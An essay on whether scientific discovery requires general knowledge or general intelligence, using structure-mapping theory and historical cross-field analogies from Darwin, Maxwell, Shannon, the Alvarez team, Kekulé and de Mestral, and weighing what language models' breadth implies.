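# Does scientific discovery require general knowledge? Analogies between distant fields and the breadth of language models

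## What the argument is about, and how an analogy carries an idea from one field to another

Scientists sometimes solve a problem in one field with an idea from another field, or from everyday life. In 1609 the astronomer Johannes Kepler was trying to explain how the sun could move the planets from a distance, a kind of influence physical scientists found abhorrent. Gentner and Markman (1997) recount that he compared the unknown power with light. Light also comes from the sun and affects distant bodies, so perhaps a power that moves planets could do the same.

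Kepler drew on light, a subject close to his own, but other discoverers drew on much more remote subjects, and nobody could have told them beforehand which ones to study. An argument about artificial intelligence starts from this unpredictability. If the next useful idea may come from anywhere, a machine able to do all of science would have to know about nearly everything, and some people conclude that it would also have to be generally intelligent. Language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, complicate the argument because they already have some knowledge of nearly every field. So must a machine that does science be general, and if so, in what sense?

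### Knowledge, intelligence and agency

"General" can refer to breadth of knowledge, which is how much a person or system knows across different fields and about ordinary life. It can also refer to general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason well across nearly all the kinds of problem that people handle. Or it can refer to general agency, the ability to choose and pursue goals over long periods in open-ended settings without step-by-step direction.

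It is easy to mistake one of these claims for another. An essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* names extracting and representing knowledge as one of the main bottlenecks in automating science. It adds that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), if one existed, could do both for all domains. That may be true, but it does not follow that only an AGI could do so.

A printed encyclopedia has breadth, but it can't reason or pursue goals. A bright ten-year-old knows far less, and has probably never heard of a resistor, but she can pick up a new game or language quickly. Agency is also distinct from breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems on several dimensions, including generality, which is roughly the range of tasks a system can handle, and goal complexity. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*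 (2026) explains that goal complexity covers breaking a large goal into smaller ones and planning over long stretches of time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the early chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 fairly high on generality. A Waymo driverless car can only drive, but it scores higher than the chatbot on goal complexity because it has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules.

General intelligence is the hardest of these to pin down. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide that into ten abilities, borrowed from the psychology of human intelligence testing, and give each ability ten points out of a hundred. Knowledge is only one of the ten. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, got nine points for general knowledge, seven for reasoning about new problems and none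 for storing new long-term memories, with a total of 57. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, but its profile is enough to show that near-complete marks for knowledge can arrive without the rest. (The knowledge in question is what a well-educated person would have come across. The test does not measure specialist science, where a model's breadth is more unusual.)

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of tests, instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), his point is that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. In 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two models trained on a wide range of text, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored 0.43% and 0.18% in unfamiliar environments that demand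 many steps. Both models are now out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do today, but they are another example of great breadth without much ability to learn something new on the spot.

Whether current AI systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could be certified only under a definition based on performance, and not under definitions based on psychological testing or on learning new skills. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), describes models as already superhuman at reading text and recalling information, while people still dispute whether they amount to AGI. Anyone who says that science requires general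 intelligence therefore needs to specify which kind they mean.

A task is called AI-complete if fully automating it would require building human-level general intelligence. Computer scientists coined the term as an informal counterpart of "NP-complete", which describes a set of problems so closely linked that a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all. Researchers can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but calling a task AI-complete expresses a belief about how hard it is.

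Such beliefs have a mixed record. The entry for *AI-complete* in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, gives human-level vision and human-level language understanding as its examples. According to the entry, every attempt at these problems as of 2003 had failed because they seemed to need so much context and intelligence. Machine translation was another common example, and language models now translate routinely. Either translation never needed general intelligence, or the models have more of it than many definitions allow. The same two possibilities are open for science.

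### How an analogy works

An analogy has a source, the familiar thing an idea comes from, and a target, the problem somebody applies it to. In a distant analogy the source lies in a different field from the target, or in everyday life. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, an overview by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, divides the process into retrieval, mapping and evaluation, and treats inference as part of mapping. Since inference is where a new idea actually appears, it is clearer to count four steps:

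1. Retrieval. Someone working on the target brings a useful source to mind, without anybody telling them that it is relevant.
2. Mapping. They line up the relations in the source with those in the target, and so work out which part of one plays the role of which part of the other.
3. Inference. They notice something in the source that has no known counterpart in the target, and suppose that the counterpart exists.
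4. Evaluation. They check the guess. The parts must correspond consistently, the guess must not contradict what they already know about the target, and, if they have a problem to solve, it must bear on that problem.

Broad knowledge matters most obviously for retrieval, since nobody can recall what they never learned. But it does not guarantee retrieval, because people often fail to think of a source they know well. Mapping and inference require reasoning, and evaluation in science may require an experiment.

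The best-known account of mapping is structure-mapping theory, which Gentner (1983) set out in *Structure-Mapping*. It holds that the quality of an analogy depends on the relations two things share, not on how much they have in common overall. Gentner illustrates this with arithmetic. "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Only the relation within each pair matters, and in every pair the second number is twice the first.

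The theory therefore separates attributes from relations. An attribute describes one object: the sun is yellow. A relation links two or more: the planet revolves around the sun. Higher-order relations link other relations, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve. To carry knowledge across, a person pairs objects in the source (call them b₁ and b₂) with objects in the target (t₁ and t₂), and then follows these rules:

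- Drop the attributes. If b₁ is yellow, that is no reason to think t₁ is yellow.
- Try to keep the relations. If R(b₁, b₂) holds in the source, suppose that R(t₁, t₂) holds in the target.
- Where there is a choice, prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Higher-order relations such as cause are what connect the system.

Gentner calls the last rule the systematicity principle. It explains a choice that people make without noticing when they compare an atom to the solar system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, and these two relations have the same form, yet people carry over only the difference in mass. They do this because mass belongs to a system with force, distance and motion. If the planet were the more massive body, the sun would revolve around it. The gravitational force between them is F = Gmm′/R², where m and m′ are the masses, R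 is the distance and G is a constant. The electrical force between nucleus and electron also falls with the square of the distance, with charges in place of masses, and neither formula includes temperature.

None of these rules depends on subject matter, so an idea can pass between fields that have no objects in common. Psychologists have disagreed about whether such rules fully explain analogy. Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that a person's goals guide the mapping, and defined analogy as similarity with respect to a goal. If Holyoak was right, a goal shapes the analogy before anyone evaluates it, and a system with a great deal of knowledge but no particular goal would struggle to tell which relations to match. However, a user's question might be enough to give it a goal.

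### Water and electricity

Teachers often explain electric circuits by comparing them to water in pipes. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, analysed the comparison with structure-mapping theory. The main matches are these:

| Water system (source) | Electric circuit (target) |
|---|---|
| Pipe | Wire |
| Pump or reservoir | Battery |
| Narrow stretch of pipe | Resistor |
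| Water pressure | Voltage |
| Narrowness of the pipe | Resistance |
| Rate of flow | Current |
| Pump, pipe and narrow stretch connect to each other | Battery, wire and resistor connect to each other |
| Flow increases with pressure | Current increases with voltage |
| Flow decreases as the pipe narrows | Current decreases as resistance grows |

The relations are in the bottom three rows. Water's attributes don't carry over, so nobody who follows the analogy expects electricity to be wet or transparent. Together, the last two rows give the gist of Ohm's law, which states that current equals voltage divided by resistance (I = V/R).

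Someone who knows about water can use the analogy to infer what happens when a circuit has two batteries instead of one. The pressure at the bottom of a reservoir depends on the height of the water. Stacking one reservoir on top of another doubles the height, so the pressure and the flow double too. Placing them side by side at the same level leaves the height and the flow unchanged, although the water lasts longer. By analogy, one can correctly predict that two identical batteries in series (one after the other) will drive twice the current of one, while two in parallel (side by side) will drive the same current as one.

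The analogy fails when somebody cuts the pipe or wire. Water pours out of a cut pipe, but the current in a cut wire stops because it needs a closed loop. A person couldn't learn this from knowledge of water alone, and would have to know something about electricity already or cut a wire and observe what happens.

Gentner and Gentner tested whether people reason with such analogies or only borrow their vocabulary. They gave circuit problems to 36 students who knew little physics, then compared the seven who consistently pictured electricity as a flowing fluid with the eight who consistently pictured it as a moving crowd. The fluid group did better on combinations of batteries than on combinations of resistors, and the crowd group did the opposite. Someone who thinks of a resistor as a gate in a barrier can easily see that two gates side by side let more people through, while someone who thinks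 of it as an obstacle in a pipe tends to conclude, wrongly, that two obstacles mean less flow. The groups were very small, but borrowed vocabulary alone would not produce this pattern of right and wrong answers.

In a second experiment the researchers taught the analogies to 18 other students. The current is higher with two resistors in parallel than with one. In the group that learned the crowd model, 93% of answers put the current at least as high, against 63% in the groups that learned a water model. The researchers had also expected the reservoir model to help with batteries, but it didn't. When they tested the students on the water systems themselves, the reservoir group got only about a third of the questions right. These students could not apply to batteries a distinction they hadn't understood in the water systems. This suggests that a slight acquaintance with many fields is not worth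 much, because a person has to understand how the source of an analogy works before reasoning from it.

### Where a language model's breadth comes from

A language model learns about many fields as a by-product of learning to predict text. Its developers collect an enormous amount of writing, including public web pages and licensed material, and have the model guess which word (or piece of a word) comes next. After each round of guesses, the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right continuations more likely. To predict both a plumbing manual and a physics textbook well, the model has to learn some plumbing and some physics, and nobody has to decide in advance that plumbing will be useful. Further training makes the model better at answering questions and working through problems.

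This puts the source and the target of many possible analogies in one model. It also gives the model practice with analogies people have already written down, such as the one between water and electricity, but that doesn't establish that the model will find an analogy nobody has written down.

Some people hold that discovery draws on so much of human understanding that only a generally intelligent machine could do all of it, which would make science AI-complete. Others reply that science always needed breadth and that language models now supply it. A third view accepts that the models have the breadth but denies that this is enough, because something still has to pick out the right piece of knowledge, see what it is useful for and pursue it through testing. This might take general agency, or much less. A separate factual question is how often discoveries depend on knowledge from distant fields,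 which famous anecdotes cannot settle.

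## Discoveries that drew on distant fields or everyday experience

The argument that science needs general knowledge depends on stories about famous discoveries, some much more reliable than others. For a few, historians have a dated notebook or a paper from the time. Others come from what the discoverer said decades later, when he knew how things had turned out and may have had an audience to please. It also helps to distinguish between what each discoverer borrowed, what he already knew, and the work he still had to do afterwards.

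### Darwin, Wallace and Malthus

By the summer of 1838 Charles Darwin believed that species change over time, but he couldn't explain why they are so well suited to the way they live. That September he read *An Essay on the Principle of Population* by the economist Thomas Malthus. Malthus wrote that an unchecked human population doubles every twenty-five years, which would make it about a thousand times larger in 250 years. No country can increase its food supply that quickly for long, so hunger, disease or war must kill many people, or people must have fewer children.

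Darwin wrote down his reaction in *Notebook D* on 28 September. He reasoned that hawks, cold and other dangers must kill about the same number of each species every year. He pictured the pressure as a hundred thousand wedges that force living things into the gaps in nature or make new gaps by pushing out weaker ones. He thought the effect must be "to sort out proper structure, & adapt it to changes".

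Darwin told the story again in *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), most of which he wrote in 1876. He recalled picking up Malthus "for amusement" in October 1838. By then, he said, he already knew that breeders produce useful animals and plants by selection, and he lacked only an explanation of how selection could work in nature.

Herbert (1971), in *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection*, found little support in the notebooks for Darwin's claim about selection, which matters much more than the wrong month. Before he read Malthus, Darwin was mainly looking for the causes of variation and the rules of inheritance, and his remarks on breeding were ambiguous. He had even noted that domestic animals soon reach the limit of their variation. Herbert suspects that the idea of natural selection made the comparison with breeding clear to Darwin, whereas he remembered the comparison leading him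 to the idea.

She also specifies what Darwin took from Malthus. The geologist Charles Lyell had already written about a universal struggle for existence, but he mostly meant a struggle between species. Lyell and Darwin had both assumed that a species produces roughly as many young as it needs to keep up its numbers. Malthus described far too many births and a great many deaths within one species, which turned Darwin's attention to competition between individuals. If individuals differ in ways that affect their survival, and their young inherit the differences, the species will change.

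Malthus wrote about human societies, so his work counts as a distant source, although not a very distant one, since he also said that all living things tend to outgrow their food. Darwin had come across Malthus's name before. According to Herbert, Darwin's copies of Alexander von Humboldt's travel books cite Malthus, and Darwin marked other passages but not those. This example shows that having access to a source does not guarantee that a scientist will use it.

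Darwin took the idea from Malthus in a day or so in 1838, but he needed another twenty-one years to develop and publish his theory. By 29 September he had moved on to notes about a baboon that had learned to wrap itself in a greatcoat. He wrote a 35-page sketch of the theory in 1842 and a 230-page one in 1844. He still had not explained why the descendants of one species grow so unlike each other, and the solution later came to him in his carriage. *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, full of evidence that Malthus could not have given him.

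Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at the idea of natural selection independently in 1858, credited the same book. In *Note on the Passages of Malthus's 'Principles of Population'*, Wallace (1909) recalled reading it ten or twelve years before his discovery. He had forgotten the individual facts, but he suddenly remembered Malthus's "positive checks" on population while he was thinking about how species change. He then compared war, plunder and massacre among people to the attacks of carnivores on herbivores and of stronger animals on weaker ones. Famine, drought and flood affect both people and animals, but animals more severely.

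This is almost a textbook description of retrieval followed by mapping, but Wallace wrote it fifty years after the event. Van Wyhe (2020), in *A.R. Wallace in the light of historical method*, points out that Wallace's 1858 essay never mentions Malthus, and that Wallace began crediting Malthus only after reading Darwin, who had done the same. Van Wyhe traces the Malthus-like passages to Lyell's *Principles of Geology*, which Wallace had with him. Smith, Beccaloni and colleagues (2020), in *Discussion on 'A. R. Wallace in the light of historical method'*, reply that the essay doesn't name Lyell either, and that Wallace had an excellent memory for everything except names and dates. They concede that no proof from the time exists. Hodge (2023), in *On Revisiting Wallace's 1858 Theory of Natural Selection*, reads the essay as an expansion of a notebook sketch from two or three years earlier, which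 raises some doubt about how sudden the idea was.

Wallace may well have remembered correctly. But if van Wyhe is right, Wallace found the crucial idea in a book he already used for his work on species, so he didn't need a distant field.

### Maxwell's imaginary fluid

In the 1850s physicists could calculate many electric and magnetic forces as attractions acting directly across empty space. Michael Faraday instead pictured lines of force filling the space between magnets or charged bodies, but he had not put this picture into mathematics. James Clerk Maxwell did, with help from an analogy between electrical attraction and the flow of heat that William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) had noticed in the 1840s.

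*Maxwell's Early Unitary View of Electricity and Fluid Mechanics* quotes Maxwell's 1856 explanation of how to turn a solved problem about attraction into a solved problem about heat. One need only substitute a source of heat for a centre of attraction, the flow of heat for the pull at each point, and temperature for potential. Maxwell called this kind of partial similarity between the laws of two sciences a "physical analogy".

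Maxwell replaced the heat with an imaginary fluid that nobody can compress. Suppose that a point source gives out a volume S of this fluid every second. None of it can pile up or disappear, so the same volume must cross every sphere around the source. A sphere of radius r has an area of 4πr², and the speed of the fluid there is therefore

v = S / 4πr².

At twice the distance from its source, the fluid moves a quarter as fast, just as the force from an electric charge falls to a quarter. A law that had seemed to require action at a distance could therefore be derived from a fluid in which each part affects only the parts next to it. Maxwell used the fluid to have something definite to reason with while he worked out the mathematics, and did not think that electricity was such a fluid.

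In *On Physical Lines of Force* (1861–62), Maxwell imagined space full of tiny vortices, each spinning around an axis that lay along a magnetic line of force. Neighbouring vortices spinning in the same direction would rub against each other where they touched. Engineers have the same problem with gears, and solve it by putting an idle wheel between them. Maxwell put layers of small particles between his vortices, and the particles' movement represented electric current. *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science* (Nersessian, 2002) reproduces his drawing, which he published with instructions for imagining it in motion.

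The model then led him to something new. As *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* recounts, he concluded, partly for mechanical reasons, that the material of his medium must be somewhat elastic. In an elastic medium the particles can shift a little even where no current flows continuously, so he added a "displacement current" to Ampère's law, which relates magnetism to electric current. In modern notation the law became

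∇ × B = μ₀(J + ε₀ ∂E/∂t).

The left side describes how the magnetic field B curls around a point, J is the ordinary current, and μ₀ and ε₀ are constants. The last term is Maxwell's addition, and it means that a changing electric field E also produces magnetism.

Elastic solids carry sideways waves, which travel at √(m/ρ), where m is the stiffness and ρ the density. Maxwell calculated the speed of such waves in his medium from an electrical measurement that Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had made in 1856. He got 193,088 miles per second, and Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light at 195,647 miles per second. Maxwell concluded that light is a wave in the same medium that causes electricity and magnetism.

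The analogy left much work to be done. Maxwell restated the theory without the vortices and wheels in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz did not produce the waves in a laboratory until the late 1880s. The analogy also led Maxwell into some errors. According to a summary of Nersessian's work on CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on cognitive science, Maxwell first had the displacement current flowing in the wrong direction.

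We know that Maxwell used these analogies because he published them, but scholars disagree about how much they contributed. Several historians, including Daniel Siegel, think he offered the vortices as a real hypothesis about how magnetism works. *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* argues instead that Maxwell used analogies in the same way all along, both to illustrate his equations and as some evidence for new conclusions. Nersessian, in *Maxwell and "the Method of Physical Analogy"*, objects to commentators who had dismissed the analogies as "merely suggestive", and argues that the vortex model helped to generate the theory.

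A mathematician from Cambridge would have known about the heat, fluids and elastic solids that Maxwell drew on, and Heimann (1970), in *Maxwell and the modes of consistent representation*, finds that the basic concepts came from Faraday, who worked in the same field. But the vortex machine didn't exist until Maxwell designed it. According to another of the CogSci Summaries notes on Nersessian, scientists often find no ready-made source for an analogy and have to construct one.

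### Shannon's switches

A relay is a switch that opens or closes when current flows through a separate circuit. By the 1930s telephone exchanges contained thousands of them. Engineers designed relay circuits largely from experience and by trial and error, and had no general method for checking whether a simpler circuit would do the same job.

Claude Shannon had degrees in both electrical engineering and mathematics from the University of Michigan, where he had learned some symbolic logic. At MIT he looked after a mechanical computer that had a complicated relay circuit to control it. In his master's thesis of 1937, *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, he showed that relay circuits obey the algebra George Boole had devised for logic in the middle of the nineteenth century. The correspondence is exact:

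| Symbol | In logic (source) | In a circuit (target) |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | Statement X is false | Switch X is closed, so current can pass |
| X = 1 | Statement X is true | Switch X is open, so current can't pass |
| X + Y | X or Y (or both) | X and Y in series |
| XY | X and Y | X and Y in parallel |

Shannon used 1 for an open switch because he was measuring how much a circuit hinders the current. (Many later textbooks use 1 for a closed switch instead.) Two switches in series block the current if either is open, just as "X or Y" is true if either statement is true.

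Suppose that current can reach a lamp along two paths. The upper path has only switch X in it. The lower path has a second contact of switch X, which opens and closes together with the first, followed by switch Y. The paths are in parallel, so the whole circuit is X(X + Y), and the algebra simplifies it:

- X(X + Y) = XX + XY, multiplying out as in ordinary algebra.
- XX + XY = X + XY, because two copies of the same switch side by side behave like one.
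- X + XY = X(1 + Y), taking out the common factor.
- X(1 + Y) = X · 1, because a permanently open gap in series with anything still blocks the current.
- X · 1 = X, because adding a path that is always open changes nothing.

The lamp therefore depends only on X, so the engineer can remove switch Y and the whole lower path. Anyone can see this by looking at such a small circuit, but the algebra works just as well for a circuit with dozens of relays, where looking isn't enough.

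Shannon still had to prove that circuits follow every rule of the algebra, deal with networks that don't break down into series and parallel parts, and show that the method was useful. His examples included an electric combination lock and a circuit that adds binary numbers. Evaluating the match was unusually easy, though, because he could do it on paper, whereas Darwin and Maxwell needed facts about the world.

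Shannon's thesis shows what he borrowed from Boole, so there is little dispute about it. Others also connected logic with circuits, although Shannon reportedly said later that nobody else had happened to know both fields. The physicist Paul Ehrenfest had suggested using the algebra of logic for telephone circuits in a 1910 book review, and Victor Shestakov in Moscow had a similar theory in the 1930s. Akira Nakashima, an engineer in Japan, began publishing an equivalent algebra in the mid-1930s. He had worked it out from the circuits themselves and only later recognised it as Boole's. Knowing Boole's algebra was therefore not necessary, but it gave Shannon a finished set of theorems, which must have saved him a lot of time.

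### The iridium layer

The broad knowledge behind a discovery can be spread across several people. In the 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez was studying limestone near Gubbio in Italy, where a layer of clay about a centimetre thick marks the end of the Cretaceous period. Geologists knew that a large share of the world's species, including the dinosaurs, had died out at about that time, but they disagreed about why. Alvarez wanted to know how long the clay had taken to form.

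His father Luis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Berkeley, suggested using the metal iridium to work out how many years the layer took to form. Iridium is very rare in the earth's crust but much more common in meteorites, and a little of it falls all the time in dust from space. If the dust arrives at a steady rate, the number of years is the amount of iridium in the layer divided by the amount that falls each year. Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, nuclear chemists at Berkeley, could measure iridium at a few parts per billion.

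They found far too much iridium for it to work as a clock. In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (1980), the four reported that iridium rose to about 30 times its background level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. They considered a nearby exploding star as the source, but it should also have left a form of plutonium, and Asaro and Michel could not find any. The team proposed instead that an asteroid about ten kilometres across had struck the earth.

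To explain how one collision could kill animals on the other side of the world, they used an analogy with the volcano Krakatoa, whose eruption in 1883 spread dust through the upper atmosphere. An asteroid would have thrown up vastly more, enough to block sunlight and stop plants from growing. A number from Krakatoa even went into one of their estimates of the asteroid's mass:

M = sA / 0.22f

Here s is the extra iridium under each square centimetre of ground, A is the surface area of the earth, and f is the share of iridium in a typical meteorite. The 0.22 is the fraction of Krakatoa's debris that they assumed reached the stratosphere.

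The measurements are in a paper from the time, but the story of who suggested what comes mainly from memoirs that father and son wrote later, which agree on the main points. Many geologists resisted the hypothesis, and its supporters had no crater as evidence until 1991, when researchers identified a buried one about 180 kilometres wide at Chicxulub in Mexico. Most specialists now accept the impact as the main cause of the extinction, though some think volcanic eruptions in India played a larger part.

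No member of the team knew geology, nuclear chemistry and the physics of impacts equally well. Walter Alvarez had to bring his father the right question, and his father had to take an interest in it. Using iridium as a clock was a reasonable idea that failed, and it was useful only because somebody saw that the failure was interesting.

### A snake and some burrs

Apart from Einstein's thought of a falling man, two of the best-known stories of discoveries that drew on everyday experience are those of August Kekulé's snake and George de Mestral's burrs.

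Benzene, whose molecule has six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms, puzzled chemists in the early 1860s. Kekulé had already proposed that each carbon atom forms four bonds and that carbon atoms link up in chains. But an open chain of six carbons has room for fourteen hydrogens, and compounds so short of hydrogen usually react much more readily than benzene does. In 1865 he suggested that the chain closes into a ring. Each carbon then has four bonds: one to a hydrogen, one to a neighbouring carbon, and a double bond, which counts as two, to the other neighbour.

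In 1890, at a celebration in Berlin of the twenty-fifth anniversary of his benzene theory, Kekulé said that he had been dozing by the fire in Ghent when he saw rows of atoms twisting like snakes, until one of them seized its own tail. He had not mentioned a snake when he published the theory. The chemists John Wotiz and Susanna Rudofsky argued in 1984 that he had made the story up. The historian Alan Rocke thinks it is broadly believable, but places the vision within years of ordinary work on the problem. Both sides can cite a joke journal from 1886 that showed benzene as a ring of monkeys holding on to one another. The joke could be a parody of a story that Kekulé was already telling his friends, or it could have given him the idea for the story.

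Even if Kekulé did dream of the snake, the dream may not have been the source of his idea that benzene is a ring. Josef Loschmidt had drawn benzene with a large circle in 1861, and Kekulé had seen Loschmidt's formulas. A chemist who has been thinking about closed chains might well dream of one. The idea also had to be tested by experiment. If the ring is symmetrical, replacing one hydrogen with another atom can give only one product, and replacing two can give exactly three, depending on how far apart the replacements are. Chemists spent years making such compounds and counting them. Kekulé himself warned his audience in 1890 not to publish their dreams until they had tested them awake.

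De Mestral, a Swiss engineer, came home from a walk with burrs stuck to his clothes and his dog. Through a microscope he saw that the burrs had tiny hooks, which caught in the loops of the cloth and in the fur. He decided to make a fastener that worked the same way, and it became Velcro. An early cotton version wore out too quickly. Nylon was tougher, but he had to learn how to harden it with heat and how to cut thousands of small loops into hooks by machine. He obtained his patents in the 1950s. The walk is usually dated to 1941, though some versions put it in 1948, and the story comes from later accounts rather than a diary.

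Velcro is an invention, not a discovery about nature. The analogy was also more literal than the others, since a nylon hook holds a loop much as a burr does. Still, it is the clearest of the six cases in which the source was an object somebody found by accident.

### Whether the source was predictable, and whether it was needed

The argument for general knowledge assumes that the discovery depended on the useful idea and that nobody could have predicted where that idea would come from. It also matters whether the source was in print, because a system that learns from text can only draw on what has been written down.

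| Case | Could anyone have predicted the source? | Was it needed? | Was it in print? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin and Malthus | Partly, since writers Darwin read had cited Malthus | Probably not, but it hastened the theory | Yes |
| Maxwell's models | Mostly, since they came from neighbouring parts of physics | Historians disagree | The parts were, but the vortex machine wasn't |
| Shannon and Boole | Yes, and Ehrenfest had suggested it | No, since Nakashima did without it | Yes |
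| The Alvarez team | The clock perhaps, but not what it would reveal | Some chemical test was, though not necessarily this one | Yes, except for the measurements |
| Kekulé's snake | No | Probably not, if it played any part | The image of a snake eating its tail is ancient |
| De Mestral's burrs | No | Hard to say | Books described burrs, but he learned by looking |

The entries on need are judgements, because nobody can rerun history. An appendix to Darwin's autobiography describes a 1786 pamphlet in which the clergyman Joseph Townsend wrote about goats and greyhounds on a Pacific island. He explained that the weakest of both species died first, while the most active and vigorous survived. So Malthus was not the only writer who could have prompted Darwin's theory. When several sources could prompt the same idea, a scientist doesn't need to know all of them, and so needs less breadth than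 any one story suggests.

A single discovery that depended on a distant source would show that a narrow machine could not do all of science. None of these six is clearly such a case. They better fit the weaker claim that broad knowledge brings some discoveries forward by years or decades, which would still be very valuable.

How much the scientists needed to know about the field they borrowed from also varied. Shannon could have learned enough Boolean algebra in an undergraduate course, and Darwin singled out one sentence of Malthus, but Maxwell needed to understand fluids and elastic solids thoroughly. All of them, however, knew the subject of their discovery well. Many other people had read Malthus, but Darwin had been collecting facts about species for more than a year, and he thought this was why the book struck him so forcefully.

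### The analogies nobody remembers

These cases are a poor sample because people chose them for having worked. In 1867, after watching a demonstration of smoke rings, Thomson, whose comparison of electricity with heat had helped Maxwell so much, suggested that atoms might be vortex rings in the ether, the invisible medium that physicists then believed filled all space. Such rings would last for ever in a perfect fluid, as atoms seemed to, and rings with different knots might be the different chemical elements. The analogy was elegant and drew on a well-understood source, and able physicists worked on it for about two decades. But it was wrong, and few people outside the history of science have heard of it.

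Most failed analogies leave even less of a record, because a scientist who thinks of a comparison and sees within hours that it doesn't work has no reason to write it down. If ten distant analogies had led to important discoveries, historians would have the same ten stories to tell whether scientists had tried a thousand analogies or a million, but the method would be a thousand times less reliable if they had tried a million.

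The stories also leave out discoveries that involved no distant source. People remember a dream about a snake more easily than a chemist who solved a problem by methodically trying the next compound on a list. To find out how much distant knowledge contributes, a researcher would have to record analogies as scientists make them, before anyone knows which will succeed, and compare the progress they lead to with the progress scientists make without them.

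## The view that discovery requires general intelligence

People who think that only a generally intelligent machine could do all of science can argue from the famous cases like this:

1. Some important discoveries need knowledge from a distant field or from everyday life.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which knowledge a discovery will need.
3. So a system that could make all such discoveries would have to be able to use knowledge from anywhere.
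4. Being able to use knowledge from anywhere is general intelligence.

If all four are true, a machine that could make every such discovery would be generally intelligent, and science as a whole would be AI-complete. Some people also assume that the machine would need general agency. Several of the writers discussed below hold something close to part of this argument, though none of them sets it out in exactly these steps.

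A lot depends on what "use" means. If using knowledge only means having it available, as an encyclopedia does, the third step is easy to accept and the fourth is false. If it means recalling the right piece, mapping it onto the problem and judging the result, the fourth step is much more plausible. But then the third step requires far more than a large store of knowledge, and stories about what Darwin had read can't establish it on their own.

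### Why some people expect general AI to come first

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk who worked for years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines general intelligence as "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics, category theory, etc." Human brains can do both astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, even though they evolved under no pressure to be good at either. Bensinger expects that if AI ever matches smart human scientists across all the work of even one hard science, it will do so only after somebody has built AGI.

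Bensinger reasons that nobody can simulate the physical world as completely as a computer can represent a Go board, so a scientist has to decide how coarsely to model it, what to leave out and which of countless possible thoughts to pursue. The problems vary so much, even within one science, that he thinks the habits guiding these decisions must be general. This argument has little to do with how many facts a scientist knows. He also points out that a general intelligence might be bad at physics because it never learned it, as is the case for many clever people.

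Bensinger separates intelligence from knowledge and thinks science needs the former. His claim is also more cautious than the four-step argument. He suspects that a narrow system could do the work in principle, and predicts only that people will work out how to build general reasoners first. This prediction could be right even if science doesn't require general intelligence.

The evidence from evolution also fits the forecast better than the claim that discovery requires general intelligence. It shows that a general brain is enough for astrophysics, but not that one is necessary. Brains evolved without astrophysics papers to learn from, but AI developers have plenty to train models on, so other routes may be open to them.

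One member of a team that surveyed AI tools for science in 2023 moved in a similar direction after the team tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on tasks such as designing experiments. The researcher, who described their view as uncertain, came to think that autonomous scientific work was more like general problem solving than they had assumed, and so more likely to emerge from a powerful general model than from a narrow one built for science. They still saw something special about science, because a new finding can discredit much of what a model learned in training.

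### Solving a problem and framing it

Bensinger's point about deciding what to think about is older than language models. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues wrote a series of programs called BACON, which rediscovered scientific laws from tables of numbers. To find Kepler's third law, BACON received each planet's distance from the sun (D) and the time it takes to orbit (P). It then followed simple rules: it looked at the ratio of two quantities if they rose together, or at their product if one rose as the other fell, and it stopped when a quantity stayed the same.

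With D in units of the earth's distance and P in years, the steps look like this:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law, and BACON found it without general intelligence or any knowledge of what a planet is.

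Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, thought that BACON's programmers had already done the difficult part. Harkness, in *Salient Sentence Summary*, reproduces their complaint that the programmers were guilty of "20-20 hindsight". Kepler had many kinds of data, which he could interpret in many ways, rather than two prepared columns of numbers.

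They made the same complaint about a program based on Gentner's structure-mapping theory. Its programmers had described each source and target in just the form that would make the analogy work. People don't start from a single fixed description of a thing. A person may know a great deal about DNA, but each analogy draws on different parts of that knowledge, as the extracts in Moson's *Chapter 4 Salient Sentences* explain. Someone comparing DNA to a zipper thinks of two strands that separate, while someone comparing it to a computer program thinks of coded instructions.

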